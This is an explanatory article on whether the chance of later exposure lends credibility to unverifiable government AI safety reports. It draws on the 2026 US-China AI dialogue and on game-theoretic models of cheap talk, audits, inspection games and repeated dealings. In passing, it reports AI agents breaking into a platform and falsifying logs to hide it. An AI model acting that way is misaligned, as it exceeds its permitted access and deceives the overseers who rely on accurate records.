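# Can the chance of later exposure make unverified state AI safety reports credible?

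## What a state's AI safety report claims and how it could be exposed later

A state AI safety report is a government's statement to other governments about tests, incidents or safeguards of AI systems developed under its jurisdiction. A government might report that its companies' most advanced model passed its tests for dangerous abilities, that a runaway program rather than a deliberate attack caused a computer break-in abroad, or that engineers can still shut down a particular system. Governments have long made similar declarations about weapons, and some arms control treaties back them with inspections. No treaty lets governments inspect a rival's AI laboratories. The receiving government therefore has to decide how much to believe a report it cannot check, from a sender that wants to be believed whether or not the report is true.

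A spy, an unhappy employee or an accident can reveal what a government left out of a false report months or years after the government made it. Exposure means that information emerges later showing that a report was false when it was made. The chance of exposure may be modest, say one in five, and the two governments will probably go on reporting to each other for years. Economists and political scientists have models that bear on how much this prospect adds to a report's credibility when the report arrives, and their results differ considerably.

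### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The question became practical in 2026, when the United States and China began to set up a channel that could carry such reports. Their talks on AI go back to 2023. At the first high-level meeting, in Woodside, California, Xi Jinping appeared serious about an emergency line, the Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026. A second round, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. Then, in spring 2026, Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with an unusual ability to break into computer systems, alarmed both governments. After President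 Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

By 21 September, Chinese and US teams had discussed AI alongside their trade consultations, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. The leaders met in Washington within days, and each government then published its own account of the outcome. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry published a single page with little detail, according to ABC News' *China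 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two accounts agreed in substance but used different terms. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese wording in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* is "AI".

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

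Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Washington had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg filed the story that The Straits Times ran as *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's (2026) Hong Kong report, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

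A day later Bessent said on CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to a single Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

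The two governments have a dialogue, a channel in principle, and an intention to compare testing methods, but most of the rest is unsettled. They have not said publicly what counts as an incident or what each would have to tell the other, and The Straits Times described even the notification mechanism as something they had agreed to explore. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a working channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected them to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. He gave the example of an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that disables a hospital.

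The published accounts mention no means of checking, such as inspections, audits or handing over test results. Exchanging testing practices only means sharing methods, so a government can describe an excellent test while withholding or misreporting its own model's results. A verification regime doesn't look close either. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may already be near the most the relationship can support.

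No government has yet committed to telling another that its models passed their safety tests. But the incident channel alone raises the same difficulty. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quoted from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the other country. The government of the country they came from would want to call it an accident even if it were an attack.

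The United States and China are already suspicious of each other over AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden and took part in the 2024 talks, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted Chinese claims to be uninterested in human-level general AI and unaware of its risks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

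### Five routes to exposure

Without inspectors, a false report has to be exposed in some other way. Intelligence services can intercept messages or break into the networks of a ministry or laboratory, and may then learn what officials knew when they wrote the report. Defectors and whistleblowers can reveal the same information, including who ordered changes to particular sentences, but often only as testimony, which a government can deny. In an incident, a model acts outside its developer's control and does something its government had said it could not or would not do. Leaks can make public internal documents or a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained system), and outsiders can use the weights to rerun the tests. Once a company releases a model, foreign researchers can also test it themselves and compare their results with the report.

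An intercepted memo or an insider's account can show that the government knew its report was false. An accident or a failed outside test shows only that the model doesn't match the report, so the government can still claim it made an honest mistake. That may well be true, because the companies hold most of the facts, and a government without the domestic reporting rules that Triolo described may unknowingly pass on a false assurance. Even the developer can be unaware of a problem for a while. In 2026, according to VOA, agents built with OpenAI models tried to hide their break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by falsifying logs.

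Outside testing covers only what a company has released, and a rival may worry most about a system that never leaves the laboratory. A released version may also have safeguards that the internal one lacks, so a test abroad that finds no problems confirms little about the model the government was reporting on.

Timing matters as much as reach, because the receiver has to act at some point. The exposure probability, *p*, is the chance that a given false report is exposed in time for its author to suffer consequences. The early exposure probability, *q*, is the chance that it is exposed before the receiver has to act. For a message sent during a cyber incident, the receiver may have only hours, so *q* could be close to zero while *p* over the following years is considerable. For a report about a model that the rival will study for two years before changing its policy, *p* and *q* may be close.

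### Cheap talk and hard evidence

Economic theory has one clear answer when exposure is impossible and another when the sender can prove its claim immediately.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes cheap talk, which is a message that doesn't itself affect either side's payoff, cannot be checked and binds nobody. In their model, the sender knows a number that the receiver does not, and the receiver picks an action after hearing the sender's message. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it higher by a fixed amount *b*, which measures how far their interests diverge. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender can never convey the exact number in equilibrium, because if the receiver believed precise statements, the sender would have a reason to inflate them. The sender can convey only a coarse message, such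 as "low" or "high", and the message gets coarser as *b* grows.

In the worked example, the number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side's loss is the squared distance from the action it wants. With *b* = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for numbers above it. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A sender at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no preference between the messages. Senders with smaller numbers do better with "low", and those with larger numbers do better with "high". Once *b* reaches one quarter, every sender would pick the same message, and the receiver does best to ignore it.

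A report that a model is safe looks like the extreme case. Suppose a government gains when its rival relaxes, and gains just as much whether its own model is safe or not. If saying "our model is safe" made the rival relax, a government with an unsafe model would say it as often as one with a safe model, so the rival would learn nothing from it. This depends on how opposed the two states' interests are, and states that both fear an AI catastrophe share some interests. Bessent spoke of both shared risks and diverging interests in the same speech. But governments with safe and unsafe models still have the same incentive to persuade the rival to drop its guard.

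By contrast, hard evidence, meaning material that a sender can show only if the claim is true, pushes senders to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman showed this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). For example, four governments might have models that fail 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent of a set of tests, and each can either show an authentic log of its results or stay silent. The government with no failures shows its log. Observers would then expect a silent government to have the average failure rate of the other three, which is 20 per cent, so the government at 10 per cent does better by showing its log too. The average for the remaining two is 25 per cent, so the government at 20 per cent also shows its log. The government at 30 per cent gains nothing by showing its log, but observers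 can infer its result because it is the only one still silent.

The result holds only under strong conditions: the receiver must know that the sender has the log, nobody must be able to forge it, and showing it must not harm the sender. AI test results make each condition hard to meet. The rival may not know which tests were run on which version of the model, the reporting side produced the log and could edit it, and a competitor could learn a good deal from detailed results about a system's strength and weaknesses. Triolo made a related point when he told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

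A report that is open to later exposure lies between these two cases. When the state issues it, it looks like cheap talk, because making the claim requires no sacrifice and no one can check it. But a false report carries a larger expected loss than a true one, and this difference could make the report somewhat informative. If the risk is negligible, Crawford and Sobel's result applies. If exposure were certain and immediate, the report would be nearly as good as proof.

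### The running example

Exposure can help the receiver in two ways. The deterrence effect is that fear of exposure prevents some lies. The informational effect is what the receiver learns when a report is exposed, or when time passes and it is not. Exposure can deter lies even if it would come years too late to guide the receiver's decision, so deterrence depends on *p* and on how much exposure would harm the author. The informational effect depends on *q*.

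Take two states. State A reports that its most advanced model is safe. Before hearing this, State B thought it 60% likely that A's model is safe, and B will relax, by dropping some costly precaution, only if it is at least 90% sure. Assume that a state with a safe model always says so and that nothing ever "exposes" a true report. Let *s* be the share of unsafe developers that would claim safety anyway. If no exposure has come by the time B must decide, its belief should be

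belief = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 · *s* · (1 − *q*)).

This is Bayes' rule. In 60 of 100 imagined cases, the model is safe and A truthfully reports it. In the other 40, the model is unsafe. If every unsafe developer lies (*s* = 1) and one lie in five is exposed early (*q* = 0.2), exposure removes 8 of the 40 false reports and leaves 32. B then faces 92 unexposed reports, of which 60 are true, so the chance that an unexposed report is true is about 65%, compared with 60% if no lies were exposed early.

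For B's belief to reach 90%, fewer than seven of the 40 possible false reports can remain alongside the 60 true ones. In the formula, *s*·(1 − *q*) must be at most one sixth. The table gives B's belief for other values.

| Share of unsafe developers that claim safety (*s*) | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% | 79% | 86% | 94% |
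| 20% | 88% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 10% | 94% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

The top left cell is cheap talk, and the report leaves B's confidence unchanged. In the top row, where nobody is deterred, even an 80% chance of early exposure doesn't bring B to 90%. That would take a *q* of about 83%, which is not modest. In the *q* = 0.2 column, B reaches 90% once *s* falls to about 21%, which means that roughly four in five of the states with something to hide must choose not to lie. So when the chance of early exposure is small, nearly all of the increase in B's confidence has to come from deterrence. Models of lie detection derive *s* from the sender's incentives, and the optimistic and pessimistic models differ in the value they give it.

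B becomes more confident in the report as time passes without exposure, but slowly. If a lie not yet exposed has a 10% chance of exposure in each coming year, and every unsafe developer lies, B needs about 17 years without exposure before its belief in the report reaches 90%. At 20% a year, it needs a little over eight years. An AI model is likely to be obsolete long before eight years have passed.

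The threshold of one sixth also depends on B's initial confidence. If B had begun at 80%, it could tolerate *s*·(1 − *q*) of up to four ninths, but at 30% it could tolerate only one twenty-first. The same report from the same state can therefore be enough for a receiver that half trusts the state and useless to one that does not. The doubts that Remler and Sullivan describe suggest that initial confidence is fairly low. The threshold also falls if some safe states don't report. If secrecy keeps half of them quiet, it halves to one twelfth, because there are fewer true reports relative to false ones.

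B can roughly estimate *q* from its intelligence services' past performance, but it cannot observe *s* at all. B would see the same long run of reports without an exposure whether A had never dared to lie or had lied every time without being found out.

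## The case that a small chance of exposure is enough

State B cannot see how many unsafe developers would lie, but it can work out when lying would be a bad bet for them. According to the optimistic view, even a lie with only a one in ten chance of exposure is a bad bet if exposure would do enough damage to the liar, so a rival that knows this can put some trust in a report it cannot check.

### When a lie is a bad bet

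Let *G* be what a state gains from a false report that never comes to light, compared with the best it could do honestly, which may mean admitting the problem or keeping quiet. Let *L* be the additional harm it suffers if the lie comes out. Suppose for now that exposure also wipes out the gain, because the rival restores the precaution it had dropped. The lie then brings *G* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*, so on average it is worth

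(1 − *p*)·*G* − *p*·*L*.

This turns negative once *p* rises above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%. A state that told ten such lies, each with a 10% chance of exposure, could expect nine gains of *G* and one loss of 9*G*, and would have done just as well by being honest.

Sometimes exposure comes too late to reverse the gain. If B has already gone two years without the precaution, A keeps whatever it gained in that time, and the lie is worth *G* − *p*·*L*. The threshold for *p* is then *G*/*L*.

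| Loss as a multiple of the gain | Chance needed if exposure cancels the gain | Chance needed if the liar keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | no chance is enough |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 11% |
| 19 | 5% | 5.3% |

With a heavy loss it hardly matters whether exposure comes early or late. With a light loss, late exposure may not deter anybody.

B doesn't know A's *G* or *L*. Suppose it thinks the ratio *L*/*G* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and that *p* is one in five, with exposure coming after B has acted but soon enough to cancel the gain. The fifth of unsafe governments with a ratio below 4 would lie. B would then be 88% confident that a report of safety was true, just short of the 90% it needs before it relaxes.

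B's hesitation then makes lying less attractive. If B relaxes after only five out of six reports, a lie gains less on average, and the share of unsafe governments that lie drops to one in six. A report that would have left B's belief at 60% as cheap talk can then raise it to 90%, even before any lie has been exposed. The result depends on the range B assumes for the ratio. If the ratio ran only from 0 to 4, B would have to disregard five out of six reports to keep lying equally rare.

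### From fines to random inspections

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) is the usual starting point for this reasoning. Becker, an economist, later recalled that he began thinking about crime when he was late for a student's examination and had to decide whether to pay for a car park or risk a ticket. In his model, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. If the offender cares only about the average penalty, doubling the fine makes up for halving the chance of conviction. Police and courts are expensive while fines cost little to collect, so a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more.

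Robert Townsend applied similar logic to reports in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). A borrower knows how well his project did, but the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. If the lender must decide in advance which reports it will always check, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower either pays a fixed sum without an inspection, or says he can't pay and the lender inspects. Townsend also gave an example in which random checks worked better. In his model, the lender checks the reports that are worth faking. Similarly, B has little reason to investigate an admission that an AI model failed its tests, so it can devote all its effort to claims of safety.

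In Kim Border and Joel Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987), a ruler who wants to tax hidden wealth does best by auditing people at random, more often the less they report, and giving some money back to those whom an audit proves honest. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) finds that the best audits are still random when people dislike risk, and that someone who told the truth should come out of an audit better off than if nobody had checked. This reward makes lying less attractive relative to honesty. If an unsafe government received a reward *R* whenever a check confirmed its honest admission, with the same probability *p*, the threshold would fall to *G*/(*G* + *L* + *R*). A loss of four times the gain would normally require a 20% chance of exposure, but a reward of five times the gain would bring that down to 10%. Exposure through defectors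 or accidents, however, mostly brings punishment for lying and no reward for honesty.

These audit models assume that the auditor can commit to audits in advance, which is hard because once fear of audits has made everyone honest, each audit wastes money and the auditor is tempted to skip it. Arms control theorists met this problem early because their inspectors could make only a few inspections. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written at the RAND Corporation, considers an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items, such as weapons off an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the field's move from test bans to accounting for nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later to missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.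 A later survey, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), describes economists' use of the same models for insurance and environmental monitoring.

In a small example of Dresher's approach, an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods. A violation is worth 1 to the state if it succeeds and −9 if the inspector catches it. Using the inspection in one period leaves the other open. By the general solution in von Stengel (2014), *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/11. Violating immediately is then worth 10/11 − 9/11 = 1/11 to the state. Waiting is worth the same, because there is a 1/11 chance that the inspection will already have been used and the state can violate safely.

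If the inspector cannot commit to announced odds of inspection, the state violates some of the time. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that if the inspector announces the odds and uses a random device that both sides can trust to choose when to inspect, the state obeys for as long as any inspections remain. Von Stengel extended the result to states that plan several violations of different value. But under the same result, once the inspections run out, the state violates in every remaining period in which it can profit from doing so.

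Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition as above for a state under an arms control treaty. The state complies if the chance of detection exceeds the gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the sanction. Arms control officials had often complained that such models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that to show honesty is a state's best choice, one has to work out what the state would gain or lose by cheating.

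He also covers the case in which a full inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, and the state's gain grows with every month the violation goes unnoticed. If the sanction is larger than a whole year's gain, the state obeys even without interim checks. Late exposure is enough in this case, but only because it is certain.

False alarms raise the threshold. An intelligence service can misread an intercept, and a forger can produce a convincing leak, so an honest state also risks punishment. If a false accusation has probability *a* and does harm *F*, Avenhaus's condition becomes *p* > (*G* + *a*·*F*)/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 1, a loss of 9, a 5% chance of false accusation and a harm of 6, the threshold rises only from 10% to 13%. But if false accusations were as common as true ones and just as harmful, honesty would not protect a state from punishment.

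Avenhaus also applies the model to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the right inspection frequency is the fare divided by the fine. He reports that the actual figures roughly matched this. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could start work, so the people most inclined to cheat faced a lower inspection rate than passengers overall.

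A government can do something similar by lying only about systems that few people know of, so the relevant *p* is the chance of exposure for the lies it would choose to tell. Leaks and accidents have an advantage over inspectors because nobody has to commit to them and they never run out. But B cannot direct them at the claims it doubts, and nobody announces a value of *p* that could deter A.

### When the receiver's reaction is the penalty

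In all these models, someone has to impose the sanction. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) shows that a fairly small chance of detection can produce complete honesty with no sanction beyond the receiver's own response. Balbuzanov starts from Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the sender wants the receiver's action to exceed the true number by *b*. He adds a private warning that reaches the receiver with probability *p* if the sender names a false number.

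The number could stand for how far B can safely relax its precautions, from 0 for a model that requires all of them to 1 for a harmless model. The two states' interests are partly aligned. A wants B to relax somewhat more than the facts justify, but only up to a point, because A would also suffer if a dangerous model got loose and B was unprepared.

With *b* = 0.1 and squared losses, a truthful sender gets an action 0.1 below the one it wants and loses 0.01. To discourage lying, the receiver overreacts to a warning, choosing 0 if the suspect claim was 0.5 or more and 1 if it was lower. Suppose *p* is 20% and the true number is 0.3, so the sender wants an action of 0.4. If it claims 0.5, it has an 80% chance of getting 0.5 and losing 0.01, and a 20% chance of getting 0 and losing 0.16. Its average loss is 0.04, four times the loss from telling the truth.

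No sender does better than this one by falsely claiming 0.5, because the action it wants, 0.4, is exactly the average of the two it might get. In general the best-placed liar loses *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared distance between the two possible actions. Under the receiver's rule that distance is never less than one half, so lying always costs at least *p*(1 − *p*)/4, and telling the truth costs *b*². Honesty is therefore best for everyone whenever

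*p*(1 − *p*) ≥ 4*b*².

For *b* = 0.1 this holds from about 4% to about 96%. The lower figure is exact. Balbuzanov shows that the upper one can go higher if the receiver switches between its two extreme responses at 2*b* instead of at 0.5. His formulas give these ranges:

| Bias *b* | Lowest *p* for full honesty | Highest *p* below certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 98.4% |
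| 0.2 | 20% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% |

At *b* = 0.1, a 4.2% chance of detection leads the sender to report the exact number instead of the "low" or "high" it would report under cheap talk. This cuts the receiver's average loss from about 0.031 to zero and the sender's from about 0.041 to 0.01. A government that doesn't yet know what its future tests will find might therefore prefer a rival who can sometimes catch it lying.

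Near-certain detection makes honesty fail because, when *p* is very high, an obvious lie becomes a dependable way to trigger the receiver's overreaction. Suppose *p* is 99%, *b* is still 0.1 and the receiver responds to a suspect claim of 0.1 by choosing 1. A sender whose true number is 0.9 wants the receiver to choose exactly 1, so it can claim 0.1 and expect to be caught. Its average loss is about 0.008, less than the 0.01 it would lose by telling the truth. The receiver can't fix this by choosing 0 instead, because a sender whose true number is 0 would then claim 0.1. That sender would lose nothing if the lie went undetected, and no more than an honest sender if it were caught.

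Allowing vague messages solves this problem. The sender can say that the number lies between 0.1 and some figure close to 1, and the receiver treats the lowest number in the range as the true one. A sender whose number is 0.9 can no longer get itself caught by sending this message, because the message is true. Only senders whose numbers fall outside the range risk a warning. Balbuzanov finds that when vague messages are allowed, full honesty is possible at every *p* above the lower limit, as long as the bias is less than a quarter.

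A small chance of exposure is enough only if the receiver reads vague statements sceptically. In an experiment reported in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023) found that people used vagueness to stay consistent with the truth while exploiting the imprecision. A government that reports "no serious failures" might well do the same.

Balbuzanov's result is harder to apply to states than the 4% figure suggests. His warning arrives before the receiver acts, so his *p* is *q*, the probability of early exposure, and a leak three years later has no effect in his model. The overreaction is also implausible. If B caught A falsely claiming 0.4, it would suspect that the true number was a little lower, since A wants B to relax more. The equilibrium requires B to conclude instead that the number is 1 and relax completely. Nobody lies in equilibrium, so nothing in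 B's experience contradicts that belief, but it would be strange for a security ministry to hold it. Balbuzanov also describes a less ambitious equilibrium in which senders above some threshold tell the truth and all the others send the same message.

The method also fails for every *p* below 100% when *b* is above a quarter. An unsafe developer that wants B to relax as much as a safe one does has a *b* well above that. If B catches the lie, the worst it can do is keep its precautions, which it would also have done after an honest admission, so *L* is zero and the threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*) is 100%. Balbuzanov shows that if a caught liar also loses a fixed amount *ε*, honesty is possible once *p* reaches *b*²/(*b*² + *ε*), and his proof doesn't require *b* to be small. This is the same threshold formula, with *b*² as *G* and *ε* as *L*. At *b* = 0.5, a penalty of 2.25 lowers the threshold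 to 10%. When interests are strongly opposed, the penalty therefore has to come from something other than B's decision about the report.

### Small exaggerations

A government may be more likely to exaggerate the safety of a mediocre model than to make up a safe one. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, keeps Crawford and Sobel's sender and receiver but adds a cost of lying equal to a constant *k* times the square of the lie's size. He notes that a fixed chance of detection and penalties that rise steeply with the size of the lie would together produce such costs. For example, a 10% chance of a penalty of ten times the squared exaggeration gives *k* = 1, as does a 20% chance of a penalty half as large.

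Very small lies carry almost no penalty under this rule, so nearly everyone exaggerates. With *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 1, a sender whose true number is 0.5 claims 0.6. The receiver expects this and subtracts the exaggeration, so it still learns that the number is 0.5. The sender gains nothing by exaggerating but would do worse by stopping, because the receiver would discount an honest 0.5 as well.

The arrangement breaks down near the top, where senders run out of higher numbers to claim. In this example, the claims of senders below about 0.86 reveal their exact numbers, and all senders above that claim the maximum. If the penalty for lying is only a quarter as large, the sender at 0.5 claims 0.85 and everyone above about 0.62 claims the maximum. Kartik proves that however large the penalty is, a group of senders at the top will still all claim the maximum.

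The two models reach different conclusions because Balbuzanov's receiver treats the smallest false statement like the largest, while Kartik's sender faces almost no penalty for a small one. Kartik's assumption seems closer to how governments behave. Few governments would break off a dialogue because a rival had reported a 2% failure rate when the rival's records showed 3%. In Kartik's model, B could still learn from inflated reports about AI models of middling safety if it knew roughly what *k* was, but it would learn least from the most reassuring reports. In the example with *k* = 1, if a state claims that a model is perfectly safe, B can infer only that the true number is between 0.86 and 1. That may be good enough for B, but what B could learn under weaker penalties may not be.

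### Tax returns and campaign statements

Tax authorities rely on occasional audits backed by penalties. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues tested how well this works on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them but not the other half. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. Other employees received no letter.

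The first round of audits showed how people behaved when they had no special reason to expect one. Evasion was well under 1% for income that employers and banks had also reported to the authority, but roughly 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Audited taxpayers declared more of this self-reported income the following year. The letters also raised declarations, and the threat of a certain audit raised them more than the threat of a 50% chance of one.

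Taxpayers therefore do respond to *p*, as the optimistic view requires, and they were almost completely honest where exposure was close to certain. But where the authority had no second source, the ordinary small chance of an audit left a lot of cheating in place. The condition *G*/(*G* + *L*) predicts this if penalties are moderate. With a fine equal to the evaded tax, the threshold is 50%, far above any normal audit rate. A developer's internal test results resemble income that only the taxpayer reports, because no third party holds a copy.

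Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested a purely reputational threat in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015). Before the November 2012 elections, they sent warning letters to a random third of 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had a branch. The letters described the damage to reputation and re-election that politicians risk when fact-checkers catch them making a false statement. The other legislators received either a neutral letter or nothing. About 1% of those sent a warning then got a poor rating from PolitiFact or had their accuracy questioned in the news, compared with just under 3% of the others.

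This is closer to a state's position, because fact-checkers cannot fine anyone. The letters reminded legislators of an existing risk of exposure without increasing it. That suggests B could benefit from letting A know how good its intelligence is, if it could do so without revealing its sources. But a small number of legislators account for the difference, and the measure includes only inaccuracies that somebody noticed. The legislators also faced voters within months, a more immediate threat than a foreign ministry usually faces.

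### Severe penalties without a court

The optimistic view pairs a small *p* with a large *L*, but research on crime suggests that this deters less than a larger *p* with a smaller *L*. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much better evidence for deterrence from the certainty of getting caught than from longer sentences. Becker already knew that people with experience of the courts believed certainty mattered more, and he reasoned that offenders must like taking risks. Someone who likes risk prefers a small chance of a large loss to a larger chance of a small one when the average loss is the same.

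Political leaders have another reason to discount a severe but distant loss, because they may leave office before it arrives. Suppose the loss is nine times the gain from lying, the liar keeps the gain even if exposed, and exposure takes five years. If a government gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before, it treats the loss as 5.3 times the gain, and the chance of exposure needed to deter the lie rises from 11% to 19%. If it gives each year only 70%, the loss shrinks to 1.5 times the gain and the threshold is 66%. A credible excuse also raises the threshold. If exposure takes away the gain as well as imposing the ninefold loss, the threshold starts at 10%. It rises to 18% if half of all exposures pass as honest mistakes and the liar loses only the gain in those cases, because the expected further loss falls to 4.5 times the gain.

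A tax authority can also rely on courts to impose penalties, but no court above the United States and China can set *L* for a false AI safety report. The loss would have to come from B's countermeasures, the reactions of allies or companies, embarrassment at home, or what A forfeits in later dealings with B. Whether governments actually impose such losses is an empirical question that the condition *G*/(*G* + *L*) can't settle. Mutual suspicion reduces *L*, since a rival that already assumes the worst has little trust left to withdraw. It also reduces *G*, because such a rival is slow to be reassured, so distrust by itself needn't raise the threshold.

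Unusually valuable lies are a bigger problem. A court can increase a fine with the size of the fraud, but a state's losses may not grow in proportion to its gains. If a false report persuaded B to delay its own programme by a year, *G* might be three times what it was when B only dropped a precaution. If *L* stayed the same, the chance of exposure would have to rise from 10% to 25% to be enough.

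## The case that repeated reporting makes honesty pay

A rival can punish a lie without a court by ending its cooperation with the government that lied. Suppose a government invents a test result, and a year later an AI agent from one of its companies accidentally breaks into a foreign hospital's computers. The government will badly want others to believe that this was an accident, but they may not believe it if the invented result has been exposed by then. On this view, the loss *L* in the condition for a single report is the value of all the future dealings that exposure would end. That loss can be large even when a year's dealings are worth no more than the gain from lying.

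### How much future cooperation can deter

The following model, made for this reference, quantifies the argument. State A gains *v* each year from cooperating with State B, for instance by having its incident reports believed. Lying adds *g* a year. A lie has a chance *h* of being exposed by the end of the year, and if it is, cooperation ends for good. State A weights next year's payoff by a discount factor *δ* relative to this year's, which reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship ends for an unrelated reason. For example, a government that values a guaranteed payoff next year at 95% of the same payoff now, and sees a one in four chance that the relationship will end for an unrelated reason, has a *δ* of about 0.7.

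Permanent cooperation is worth *v* + *δv* + *δ*²*v* and so on, which adds up to *v*/(1 − *δ*). Exposure takes away everything from next year on, or *δv*/(1 − *δ*). A lie therefore costs *h* times that amount on average, and honesty pays if the cost is at least *g*, which means that

*h* ≥ *g*(1 − *δ*)/(*vδ*).

A government that plans to lie every year faces the same condition, because it makes the same choice each year. If lying adds as much as cooperation brings (*g* = *v*), honesty pays only if the exposure rate is at least 11% a year at *δ* = 0.9, 43% at 0.7 and 100% at 0.5. These match the thresholds for a single lie whose author keeps the gain, with *L* equal to 9, 2.3 and 1 times the gain. The logic is the same as for a single report, except that repetition determines *L*, which rises steeply with patience.

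So far a lie is safe once the year is over, which is too generous to the liar, since files and witnesses last longer than that. Suppose instead that A tells one lie, and that in every later year it still has the same chance *h* of coming out. The expected cost is then

*hδ*/(1 − *δ*(1 − *h*)) × *v*/(1 − *δ*).

The first factor is the chance of exposure, with later exposures counting for less. The second is how much permanent cooperation would be worth at the time cooperation ends. The table shows the largest gain, in years of cooperation, that this loss can outweigh.

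| Yearly exposure rate (*h*) | *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.7 | *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 1.1 | 0.33 |

At an exposure rate of 5% and a *δ* of 0.9, fear of exposure deters any lie worth less than about 3.1 years of cooperation. If the lie were safe after its first year, fear of exposure would deter only lies worth less than half a year. Whether the risk continues past the first year makes little difference to an impatient government. At *δ* = 0.5, even a continuing risk deters only lies worth less than about a tenth of a year. Patience matters more than detection over this range. Raising the exposure rate from 5% to 20% roughly doubles the deterrent at *δ* = 0.9, but lowering *δ* from 0.9 to 0.7 removes almost nine tenths of it. Rapid AI progress might well cause such a fall in *δ*.

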